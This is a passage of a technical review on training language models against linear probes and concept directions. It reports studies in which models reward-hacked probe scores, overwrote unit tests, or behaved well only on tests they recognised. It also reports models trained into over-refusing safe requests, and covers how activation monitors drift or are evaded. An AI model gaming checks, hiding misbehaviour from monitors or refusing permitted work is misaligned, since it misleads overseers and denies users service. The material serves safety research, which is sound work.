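The padding figures come from the same probe that shaped the training, so other evidence matters more. A GPT-4.1 judge that did not see the probe's scores rated 73% of the filtered model's answers as faithful on LiveCodeBench, compared with 49% for ordinary training. In pairwise comparisons across four kinds of task, a judge found the ordinary model's answers more padded 57% to 72% of the time. Some headline reductions are less impressive than they look. The 100% reduction on grade-school mathematics, for example,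 is a fall from three padded answers in 500 to none.

How a designer obtains the direction also matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) trained two chat models to give less harmful answers, using scores from a frozen copy as the reward. It compared a difference in means with three kinds of trained probe. In a test that forced each answer to begin as if complying, harm scores were 0.02 to 0.04 with the difference in means and 0.31 to 0.44 with the probes. One explanation is that a trained probe uses any feature that improves detection, including features that can change without making the answer safer. However, the comparison favours the difference in means, because all the methods used the settings that had worked best for it. Each condition was also run only once.

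### Limiting what the probe can reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two ways to use the Countdown probe without basing the whole reward on it. Both used the verifier and started from the earlier fine-tuned model.

The first multiplied the probe's score by the verifier's. A wrong equation could then earn at most 0.1, however confident the reasoning sounded, while a correct one with a probe score of 0.5 earned 0.5. Accuracy on the first equation was 61.1%, against 58.3% with the verifier alone, and there was no collapse. The researchers do not treat the difference as a reliable improvement, since it was not significant when they counted only one answer per problem (p ≈ 0.18). Style can still affect the reward, but mainly by making one correct answer score higher than another.

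The second used the probe to choose which answers to train on. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to the update, which still used the verifier's rewards. First-equation accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. The average number of equations per answer fell from 1.83 to 0.91. The researchers describe this as the model learning to commit early and get it right, but an average of 0.91 also means that at least 9% of answers contained no equation.

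They proposed a third use, as a baseline, but didn't test it. In their training method, each answer's reward is compared with the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. The proposal replaces that average with the average probe score of the other answers:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the probe scores for all answers except i

Here rᵢ is the verifier's reward. The baseline, b, doesn't depend on answer i, so its average contribution to the gradient is zero:

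E[b·∇log π(yᵢ)] = b·∇Σπ(y) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. A flaw in the probe could therefore make training noisier but couldn't reward a particular style. It is unknown whether the probe would reduce noise compared with the usual average.

The filter in *Drop the Act* limits the probe in a similar way. It keeps the verifier's reward if the padding score is below a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, so lowering the score further does not increase the reward. Even with this limit, the final model solved 24 of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 28 after ordinary training, a difference small enough to be chance. Parekh and Goyal report an improvement from 30% to 37% on this benchmark, but those figures are each model's highest scores during training.

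Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, used a concept direction to reduce the reward for hacking. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. The direction was the difference in means between sentences with and without the idea of an illegitimate shortcut, none of them about programming. They standardised each answer's score as z and changed the reward only when z was above zero, either by subtraction or by multiplication:

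- r′ = r − αz
- r′ = r·(1 − ασ(z))

With α = 2, subtraction cut the hacking rate from 99.9% to 64.8% on Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 47.8% on Llama 3.2 3B. Multiplication cut it to 24.9% and 15.1%. Multiplication also made both models better at solving the problems honestly, although they still solved only 12% and 5% of them.

The formulas suggest that much of this difference comes from the size of the penalty. A successful hack gets a reward of 3.5, which at z = 1 falls to 1.5 with subtraction and −1.6 with multiplication. With α = 2, multiplication makes the reward negative for every successful answer with an above-average shortcut score. A fairer comparison would match the size of the two penalties. Wu and Tang write that they read the activation at the last token of the prompt. This description is probably incomplete, because that activation is the same for every answer to the prompt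 and so couldn't be used to distinguish a hack from an honest attempt.

Most of these methods need a reliable verifier, which limits their value because probes are most attractive where no verifier exists. The blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a similar small experiment, in which a probe detected reward hacking almost perfectly in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. But the hack was copying a number from the prompt, and a simple text search detected it about as well.

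Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs differed in how much a wrong answer could gain from a high probe score. They summarize their results as a rule that a probe is safer the less "gradient access" the model has to it. That term is misleading because no gradient passed through the probe in any run, and the score entered training as a plain number.

### Why RLFR did not fail in the same way

RLFR, the method that trained Gemma to correct its false claims, also used probe scores as a reward but trained for 360 steps, compared with 100 in the other study. It did reduce false claims, though mostly with the help of inserted corrections. The two studies differ in many ways, and no experiment has tested any of these differences on its own.

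| Difference | Countdown | RLFR | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model whose activations the probe reads | Latest checkpoint | Frozen original | Yes, on other tasks |
| Other parts of the reward | None | Checks by a judge, and caps | Partly |
| Room for real improvement | Harder arithmetic | Retracting a claim is easy | Yes, on another task |
| Failures in the probe's training data | Wrong answers from one model | About 357,000 failed corrections | No |
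| What the probe reads | One token before the answer | The whole correction | No |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.02 | Only with a lie detector |
| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 12 billion | No |

Fel and colleagues found that a scorer that changes during training can also work, although the frozen scorer is the most obvious explanation. They trained Qwen3.5 9B on a version of Countdown in which it could open a forbidden file containing the exact target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of opening the file to 100% within about ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a concept score from the reward, computed either on the current model or on a separate frozen one. Both methods nearly eliminated the behaviour, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems without the file. Letting gradients through the score also worked, so success in this experiment did not depend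 on freezing the scorer or blocking gradients.

That experiment still rewarded correct equations, which may have kept the model on task. For harmfulness, the concept score was the only reward, apart from a KL penalty, but the current and frozen scorers still led to almost equally low harm scores over 50 updates. A changing scorer therefore isn't enough by itself to cause the Countdown failure, though it may have contributed.

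A frozen scorer also doesn't prevent the problem when training continues for longer. Fel and colleagues continued the harmfulness training for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The harm score stayed at about 0.01, but the answers to harmful requests turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases, because the training rewarded text that accompanies refusal. The models also answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests, down from 98% before training.

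The other parts of the reward probably matter. Multiplying by the verifier prevented the collapse in Countdown. RLFR has no verifier, but its judge gives no positive reward to unreadable or vague responses. The judge doesn't check facts, so a specific, well-written falsehood could still pass. Prasad and colleagues did not report training without the judge, which would show how much the judge contributed.

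Wu and Tang tested how the chance to succeed honestly affects reward hacking, which corresponds to the cost of c in the two-feature example. Their models first tried to overwrite the tests and failed, then tried to solve the problems honestly, and later returned to hacking with a method that worked. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, though Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, hacking returned sooner. Honest improvement may have been difficult for the small Countdown model, which had already trained for 100 steps with the verifier in the first run. In RLFR, by contrast, the model could quickly learn to retract false claims.

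The probes' training data may be the most important untested difference. The Countdown probe was trained on examples from a model whose correct answers tended to follow the template, and no one had balanced those examples for style. In the RLFR correction probe's training data, 73% of the attempts had tried to fix an error and failed. Many of these probably looked like good corrections, so style alone would have been a poor predictor of success. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting correct and incorrect answers in the same neutral style before fitting the probe, but did not try it.

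The stronger KL penalty may also have helped, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with a lie detector. The penalty weights are not directly comparable, since the two studies used different rewards and training methods. RLFR also replaced its reference model with the current student every 192 steps, so the penalty did not tie the student to the original Gemma throughout. As intended, the student's word probabilities differed from the original model's more on false claims than on true ones, by 10% to 20%, although the gap varied a lot between runs.

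Differences in how the studies measured success could explain part of the contrast. Countdown had an exact verifier, so any gap between the probe's scores and the truth was visible. RLFR relied only on Gemini's grades, which the probes had been trained to predict, so a style that caused errors in both could have gone unnoticed.

A useful next experiment would repeat the Countdown runs with a frozen scorer and a probe applied to both the equation and the reasoning. It would fit one version of the probe to ordinary answers and another to answers rewritten in a uniform style. Comparing the two would show whether better examples are enough to keep training from finding another correlate.

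## How directions move during training

A frozen scorer protects a probe only from changes in the student's own activations, so its value depends on how much those activations change. Ordinary training moves them even when no probe is part of the objective. A probe fitted beforehand can then mislead for three reasons:

- A shift moves all activations by the same amount. The direction is still right, but the probe's threshold is wrong.
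- A rotation turns the direction along which the model represents the concept, so the probe's direction is wrong.
- A change of meaning occurs when the old direction comes to track something other than the concept.

Four measurements help to distinguish them. Each uses labelled texts that the designer runs through the model before and after training.

| Measurement | Shift | Rotation | Change of meaning |
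|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe's accuracy at its old threshold | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Old probe's AUC | Stays the same | Falls | Falls, possibly below 0.5 |
| Cosine between old and refitted probes | Stays near 1 | Falls | Usually falls |
| Refitted probe's AUC | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls if the concept is no longer readable |

In the earlier example, harmful and benign texts had average readings of +2 and −2. Raising every reading by 2 would make the probe flag half of the benign texts. Its accuracy would drop from 98% to 75%, but its AUC would stay at 0.998.

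The effect of a shift depends on how training uses the probe. Adding the same amount to every answer's score changes nothing in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. It also leaves preference labels unchanged, because they depend only on which answer scores higher. But it does change which answers pass a fixed threshold and the value of a penalty on the probe's output. A rotation can do harm in all of these cases because it changes the order of the scores.

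A change of meaning is harder to identify. If the concept has moved to a perpendicular direction and something else now occupies the old one, all four measurements look the same as for a 90-degree rotation. Reading the texts that score highest along the old direction would help tell them apart. The labelled texts must also include cases like those that training produces. The AUC of Yeung and Ramaswamy's correctness probe fell only from 0.982 to 0.953 when they moved it between checkpoints, but the probe still failed as a reward.

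The cosine between checkpoints also needs a baseline, because probes fitted to one unchanged model can point in quite different directions, as the ten toxicity probes did. A low cosine may therefore reflect noise in the fitting. Fitting two probes to the original model on different samples shows how much of the difference is noise.

### A rotation, worked through

Take the same two groups, 4 units apart with a spread of 1 in every direction. If the line between their averages turns by an angle θ, the old probe registers a gap of only 4cos θ. The difference between a random harmful reading and a random benign one has a standard deviation of √2, so the old probe's AUC is

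AUC = Φ(4cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The last column of the table shows how far the concept's new reading moves when training pushes an activation one unit along the old direction.

| Rotation | Old probe's AUC | Old probe's accuracy | Refitted probe's AUC | Effect of a one-unit push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 | 1.00 |
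| 30° | 0.993 | 96% | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| 60° | 0.92 | 84% | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 0.69 | 64% | 0.998 | 0.17 |

At 60 degrees, the old probe still looks like a good detector, but pushing along it has only half the original effect on the concept. The push also moves the activation 0.87 units in a perpendicular direction, which may affect something else. A designer who checks only the AUC would notice the problem late. Similarly, a vector that stays fixed while the model trains, as in preventative steering or VSPO, supplies half as much of the trait as intended after a 60-degree rotation.

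Rotation is also harder to notice with a strong probe than with a weak one, because it lowers the strong probe's AUC less. A 30-degree rotation lowers this probe's AUC by 0.005, but it would lower the AUC of a probe that starts at 0.85 to about 0.82.

Detection also transfers better than steering between different models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) fitted a linear map between pairs of models on neutral text and used it to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. The transferred mean differences kept less of their steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs. Two checkpoints of one model are presumably more alike than two separate models, so these losses are probably larger than losses within a single training run.

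### What ordinary training does to a direction

The clearest evidence on rotation comes from OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a probe direction at each stage for whether the model is being tested. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and in the final reasoning model had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another (less than 4 degrees apart). The base model's direction had a cosine with the later ones of 0.72 (about 44 degrees) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the 32-billion-parameter model. The agreement among the later stages suggests that the fitting added little noise, so most of the difference from the base model is probably real.

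*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found rotations of similar size, with little effect on detection. Tsatsos applied safety probes from base models to their successors. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, rotated the direction by 30 to 35 degrees in four models, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. Instruction tuning rotated it by 17 degrees in two Qwen models, where the AUC rose slightly.

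Other directions in the distilled models turned by about as much as the safety direction, so the rotation was not specific to safety. By simple geometry, a probe should keep 87% of its signal after a 30-degree turn, but the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. This may be because part of the turn is in dimensions where activations hardly vary, so it adds to the angle without affecting the probes' readings.

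Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found larger losses after fine-tuning. Duan fitted linear probes to two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and private information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Some updates only quantised the model (stored its weights at lower precision). Others trained a LoRA adapter, in one case on a quantised model (QLoRA).

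| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

In the 42 cases that Duan checked, refitting the probes to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests that the directions had rotated or moved in a similar way and that the concepts had not been lost. Across all updates, 57% of the privacy probes lost at least 0.05 AUC before refitting, compared with 8% of the probes for unsafe requests. Fine-tuning for refusal left the unsafe-request probes mostly intact, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily spoil the probe for a related concept.

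In a smaller check of 12 cases, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. Most of the training methods in earlier sections score responses, so results from prompt probes may understate how much drift affects those methods.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), by Bakker and Louizos, reports similar losses. Standard probes on Qwen2.5 3B lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUC after small amounts of refusal training. They also tested probes that use an activation's similarity to the activations of a fixed set of anchor texts, and these lost less than 0.05 on average in every setting. This method is geometrically appealing because rotating the activations of a text and its anchors together doesn't change the angles between them.

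Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show that a shift between model versions can make a probe flag many more benign prompts even when its AUC hardly changes. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on one public model, then applied the same probe and threshold to its successor. In the worst case, the step from the base Mistral 7B to its first chat version, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons.

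The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In that one, a later update of Mistral's chat model, the probe's detection of harmful prompts dropped from 74% to 37%. Shire and Kim tried resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts in nine comparisons, which brought the false alarm rate back to 1% in all of them and needed no new labels.

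The benign scores change in spread as well as in average. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the change in false alarms using only the change in average, and came within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 cases. Adding the change in spread raised this to 90%. In the 22 cases where the false alarm rate had clearly moved, the average alone succeeded in 9, and both together in 17.

They also fine-tuned the base Mistral model themselves, on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps on a safety data set, false alarms at the worst-affected layer were 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. With each dimension scaled by its usual spread, the average benign activation had moved 51 units. The movement was almost perpendicular to the probe, at a cosine of 0.04, but it was large enough to shift the activation 51 × 0.04 ≈ 2 units along the probe's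 direction, towards the harmful side. Longer training on the same data did less damage.

Shire and Kim found small changes in AUC, which are hard to reconcile with Duan's results, and they could not explain the difference. Part of it may come from how the studies measured change. Shire and Kim tested harmfulness probes at the layer where the probes worked best and averaged over tokens, while Duan included several concepts, read one token, and counted all six layers tested. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw AUC drop by up to 0.11.

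Late stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, seem to affect probes least. In Shire and Kim's data, the final step of OLMo 2's training, from the DPO model to the finished one, changed the false alarm rate by only 6% and left the AUC the same. The false alarm rate rose almost sixfold from the base model to the supervised fine-tuned model, but the prompt format also changed between the two.

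*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same pattern with refitted probes for information given earlier in the prompt. The probes' accuracy rose from 79% to 95% during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In a separate run of 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming, the refitted probe's accuracy showed no clear trend, even though the model's accuracy at recalling such information fell from 59% to 51%.

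Training often makes concepts easier to read with a probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes to successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. With a million labelled examples, the probe's error fell from 0.286 early in pre-training to 0.111 in the finished base model, and post-training lowered it further. A refitted probe can therefore have a higher AUC than the old one ever had, and comparing the old probe only with its own past performance would miss this.

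None of these measurements shows that a direction has kept its meaning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly reuses the base model's features but changes when and how strongly they are active. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model could reconstruct the chat model's activations about as well as the base model's. But if a feature is now active in different contexts, its old label may be wrong even though its direction hasn't moved.

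### Whether fine-tuning undoes steering in the weights

Another way to study drift is to write a steering effect into the weights, fine-tune the model on something else, and see whether the effect survives. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues did this with five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed or weakened the refusal direction, and another amplified a direction for brief answers. They then trained every weight in each model, using either supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or reinforcement learning with a reward model (RLHF).

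| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 90% | 108 |
| After the edit | 6% | 61 |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 69 |
| Edit, then RLHF | 7% | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, even though only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. The loss ranged from 44% on one model to 100% on another. The instruction data contained little that opposed brevity, and most of the edit's effect on brevity survived on three of the five models. RLHF left both effects almost intact. Its reward model penalised compliance with harmful requests, but the edit had nearly eliminated refusals, so there were few to reinforce. The two kinds of training also used different data, so the results don't show that RLHF generally preserves these effects better.

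Glass and colleagues then checked whether training had restored the original weights. If E is the edit and U is the later change from fine-tuning, the share of the edit that training reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. The share is 1 if U exactly undoes E and 0 if the two are unrelated. It never exceeded 0.79%, even in models that had gone back to refusing. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered refusal by another route and left the edit in place.

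If that is right, the old refusal direction no longer controls refusal in these models, and a probe or penalty that uses it would target the wrong thing. But they did not test this by ablating the direction again, and the weights alone can't show whether it is true. Suppose a layer has 4,000 inputs, the edit removes an equal amount of weight along the direction from each, and refusal depends on only 30 of those inputs. Restoring those 30 would reverse 0.75% of the edit and bring refusal back along the old direction. Fine-tuning did affect the steering direction, changing the weights 2.9 times as much along it as along random directions. Comparing the readings on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning would show which explanation is right.

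These results are also relevant to models trained to reproduce a steered state. If a customer later fine-tunes such a model, the behaviour may not last, even when most of the weight change does.

### Change within one conversation

A direction can change its meaning without any training. Most probes in earlier sections were trained on short prompts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a probe still works later in a dialogue. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they fitted a logistic probe for factual answers to yes-or-no questions, using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then calculated a margin by subtracting the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one and adding up the differences over many questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores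 false answers as more factual than true ones overall.

A prompt announcing "opposite day", followed by two examples of reversed answers, turned the margin negative. A direction for ethical answers also flipped. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to its training data and refitted it.

They then replayed two conversations to the model, one about whether it was conscious and one in which it made increasingly grand claims about chakras. The improved probe still worked on general science questions, but the margin turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

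Gemma had not written either conversation, but the effects were similar when it wrote its own replies. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories changed the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that the readings reflect the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in what it knows.

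This is a serious problem for a factuality reward, because wherever the margin is negative, false answers get a higher reward on average and training would teach the model to stay in its role. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model could produce the same error, because the copy processes the same conversation. Refitting the probe on short prompts wouldn't help, since it still works on those. Adding long conversations to the probe's training data might help, but the opposite-day examples did not prevent the probe from failing in the other conversations. For rewards on factual claims, a designer could copy each claim into a fresh prompt and score it there, if the claim makes sense out of context.

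The evidence comes from a few deliberately extreme conversations, and nobody trained a model on these readings. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. If it continues to grow with size, results from small models will be misleading about how reliable a direction remains in larger models.

Steering can be affected too. In some conversations, Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing along a direction had opposite effects on the answer at different points. The theory of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering changes a prior belief and context supplies evidence, doesn't predict such reversals, but it does explain how a fixed push can be overwhelmed. For a concept c and a context x, they write

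log-odds of c = log-odds before x + evidence from x

Steering adds a roughly fixed amount to the first term. Suppose the log-odds of an unwanted persona start at −4, a probability of 2%, and a long conversation adds 5, raising the probability to 73%. Steering that subtracts 2 lowers it to 27%, but 2 more units of evidence bring it back to 73%. Because probability changes fastest near 50%, behaviour can switch abruptly as the context grows.

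The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities observed on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples of a persona in the prompt. If training towards a steered state also works like a fixed change in the prior, long contexts could override it in the same way, though the experiments did not test models trained this way.

### Comparing the remedies

Designers have three main ways to keep drift from spoiling a training signal.

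| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy as scorer | All drift in the student's activations | A second model must process every answer | Exploitable correlates, unfamiliar text, changes within a conversation |
| Periodic refitting | Shifts and rotations | Labelled examples, run through the current model each time | Exploitable correlates, and new text that the labelled examples don't cover |
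| KL penalty | Large changes in the text the model writes | Slower progress on wanted changes | Changes in activations that leave the text alone |

A frozen copy is the simplest choice for rewards and preference labels. It matters less when the student's activations hardly drift, and RLFR's reward probes picked equally good responses when run on the trained student. But a frozen copy can't replace the student in a penalty on activations, because its activations don't depend on the student's weights. The main defence for such a penalty is refitting the probes. Libon and colleagues refitted their harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, and the resulting models were much less harmful than those trained without refitting.

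How often to refit a probe depends on whether it is part of the loss. OLMo's direction for recognising tests turned by less than 4 degrees over whole stages of training without a probe in the loss, so occasional refitting might be enough in that case. But when a frozen probe was in the loss, readings on Llama had shifted within about five steps, so refitting every few hundred steps would leave the model plenty of time to exploit the old probe.

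Some simpler repairs fix only part of the problem. Resetting the threshold corrects a shift but not a rotation. Duan instead fitted a linear map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, using unlabelled prompts run through both models, and then applied the old probe. All 111 probes that needed repair recovered at least half of their lost AUC or returned to an AUC above 0.70. But when Shire and Kim tried such maps, one common type left the false alarm rate well off target in every case, so a designer who uses the probe as a filter would also have to reset the threshold.

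The KL penalty works best alongside a frozen copy, and it keeps the student's answers closer to the kind of text on which the probe was accurate. Combining the penalty with refitting is less reliable, because the refitted probe learns from old labelled answers and may be wrong about the student's new ones. Labelling a sample of the student's current answers before each refit would partly fix this, but it would require the human or model judgements that the probe was meant to avoid.

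## How to check that training changed the behaviour

A probe that stays accurate throughout training doesn't show that the model behaves better, and neither does a rise in the score used as the objective. Training keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that exploit the probe's errors. In the Countdown runs, the probe's score reached 0.99 while most of the equations were wrong. The score is informative mainly when it fails to improve, because that means the run was too short or the signal too weak to test the objective.

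Any test that a designer uses to choose between runs has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 20 settings all produce models that lie on 20% of prompts, and the designer tests each model on 100 prompts. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so the model with the best result will appear to lie on only about 13% of prompts. Testing the chosen model on new prompts removes this bias.

### What each check can miss

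The model's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks is the most direct evidence that training changed it. The tasks should differ from the training data in subject, format and any feature the probe may have learned instead of the concept. For example, the tests of concept ablation fine-tuning reversed the misleading cue. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, since an automatic grader can mark a page of numbers as safe.

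Behavioural tests often miss rare failures. If a model passes n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 passes only show that the rate is probably below 1%. A failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 answers on average has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 tests. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce about 100 failures.

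They also miss failures that disappear when the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of real requests and of tests it doesn't recognise, but never on the 90% of tests it does recognise. The measured rate is then 2%. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes evidence of such recognition from a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors used a tool that turns activations into text. One model writes a description of an activation, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

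The tool's descriptions suggested that Claude was aware of being tested more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never said so in its answers. The tool also gave a reading of 4% in ordinary use, where there was no test to recognise, so some of the 10 results may be mostly noise. The readings changed as expected when the researchers steered Claude's awareness or made the tests more realistic, which is better evidence that the tool was measuring awareness of being tested.

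A held-out probe can show only whether the improvement in the score is specific to the probe used in training, and a refitted probe can show only whether the concept is still readable. A held-out probe is also an independent check only if its errors are independent of the training probe's errors. In the earlier example of a probe that reads two features, training on 0.8c + 0.6z raised the concept c by 0.2 and the style z by 1.2, which increased the score by 0.88. A held-out probe fitted to similar data might read 0.6c + 0.8z, and its score would rise even more, by 1.08, though nearly all of that increase would come from style. A probe fitted to examples in which style doesn't vary with the concept would read only c, and its score would rise by 0.2. A second data set is therefore more useful to a designer than a second probe fitted to the same data.

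Steering tests check whether the behaviour depends on a direction. After training, the designer adds or ablates the direction and compares the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. Probes are not enough because they find correlations, not causal variables, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes. Steering can also make a model less likely to treat a prompt as a test. In Anthropic's study of test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, simple steering worked better than more complex methods, according to Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

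A steering test may show no effect because the steering was too weak, or because the behaviour also depends on other directions. It may also show a large effect because steering put the model in a state it never enters on its own. These tests often use too little data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 25% to 17%, a test needs about 400 answers for each direction, roughly four times as many as the Countdown study used.

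Benchmarks unrelated to the target can reveal side effects, such as the changes in refusal that preventative steering caused while MMLU scores stayed level. They miss side effects that nobody thought to test for. Running more benchmarks also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent benchmarks and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change when nothing has changed. The designer needs to compare the results with the original model to tell whether a behaviour is new, and with a model trained on the same data without the concept direction to tell whether the direction or the data caused it.

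### Reading the results together

Behaviour on new tests decides whether the objective worked. The other results help explain why, and show whether a monitor would still be possible.

| Behaviour on new tests | Training score | Refitted probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Improved | Separates the cases | The model recognises the concept and acts well |
| Good | Not improved | Separates the cases | Something else changed the behaviour, or the old probe has drifted |
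| Good | Improved | Finds no signal | Ambiguous |
| Bad | Improved | Either | The objective failed |
| Bad | Not improved | Either | The training was too weak to tell |

A model usually has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse only the harmful ones, so a refitted probe that still separates harmful from benign text is not a sign of leftover bad intentions. Libon and colleagues' honesty training fits the first row, since their Qwen model gave more honest answers and refitted probes still detected dishonesty almost perfectly. But refitted probes worked just as well on their models that stayed harmful, so the probe result means little without a measure of behaviour.

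When the score has improved but the behaviour is bad, scoring the new answers with the original model helps find the cause. If those scores are low, the student's activations have shifted, and the designer should freeze the scorer or refit the probe. If they are high, the student has learned to write text that the probe wrongly scores highly, and the designer needs better examples or a different reward.

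If the model behaves well but a probe finds no signal, there are several possible explanations. The model may no longer represent the distinction because it no longer needs it, or it may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The probe may also have been fitted to poor data. If the model has stopped lying, its own answers contain no lies for the probe to learn from, so the labelled texts should come from elsewhere. As a control, the designer can refit a probe for another concept that training should not have affected. If that probe also fails, the problem is probably in the fitting or in a general change to the activations.

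Steering against test awareness can reduce the ambiguity, but a bad result is more informative than a good one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that training really changed the behaviour and a 20% chance that the model behaves well only on tests it recognises. Ordinary tests hardly change these odds, because the model would do well on them either way. Suppose also that steering brings out bad behaviour in 60% of models that behave well only on tests they recognise and, as a side effect, in 5% of those that really changed. If bad behaviour appears, the chance of a real change drops from 80% to 25%. If none appears, it rises only to 90%. Nanda holds a similar view of interpretability in general. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a passage in which Nanda is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

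### The dispute over training on internals

The main objection to training on a model's internals is that it can damage the tools these checks rely on, making the checks less useful. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known versions of this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes thoughts more aligned and partly makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the tools for analysing that process, because people use those tools to learn when a model is misbehaving.

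The damage can occur without the model deliberately hiding anything. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares it to natural selection: training removes the bad behaviours that a detector catches, further training creates new ones, and those that the detector misses accumulate. Suppose each round of training creates 10 bad behaviours, and the developer trains away the 9 that a detector finds. After 20 rounds, 20 bad behaviours remain and the detector finds none of them. A second detector that also catches 90%, but whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would find about 18. If both detectors miss the same behaviours, the second would also find none.

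The main reply is that this arithmetic applies equally to training on behaviour. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that every training signal is a proxy for what the designer wants. By convention, developers may train on behaviour but not on written reasoning, and they mostly ignore internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on internals, and thinks whether to do it depends on facts nobody has yet established. Using internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as acting well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching.

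A commenter on the post answers that training on internals leaves a developer with nothing deeper to check, whereas after training on behaviour they can still check the written reasoning and then the internals. Nanda responds that there are many tools for studying internals, and they may not all fail together. Non-linear probes may still work when linear ones stop working, and a probe for one concept may still work after training against another.

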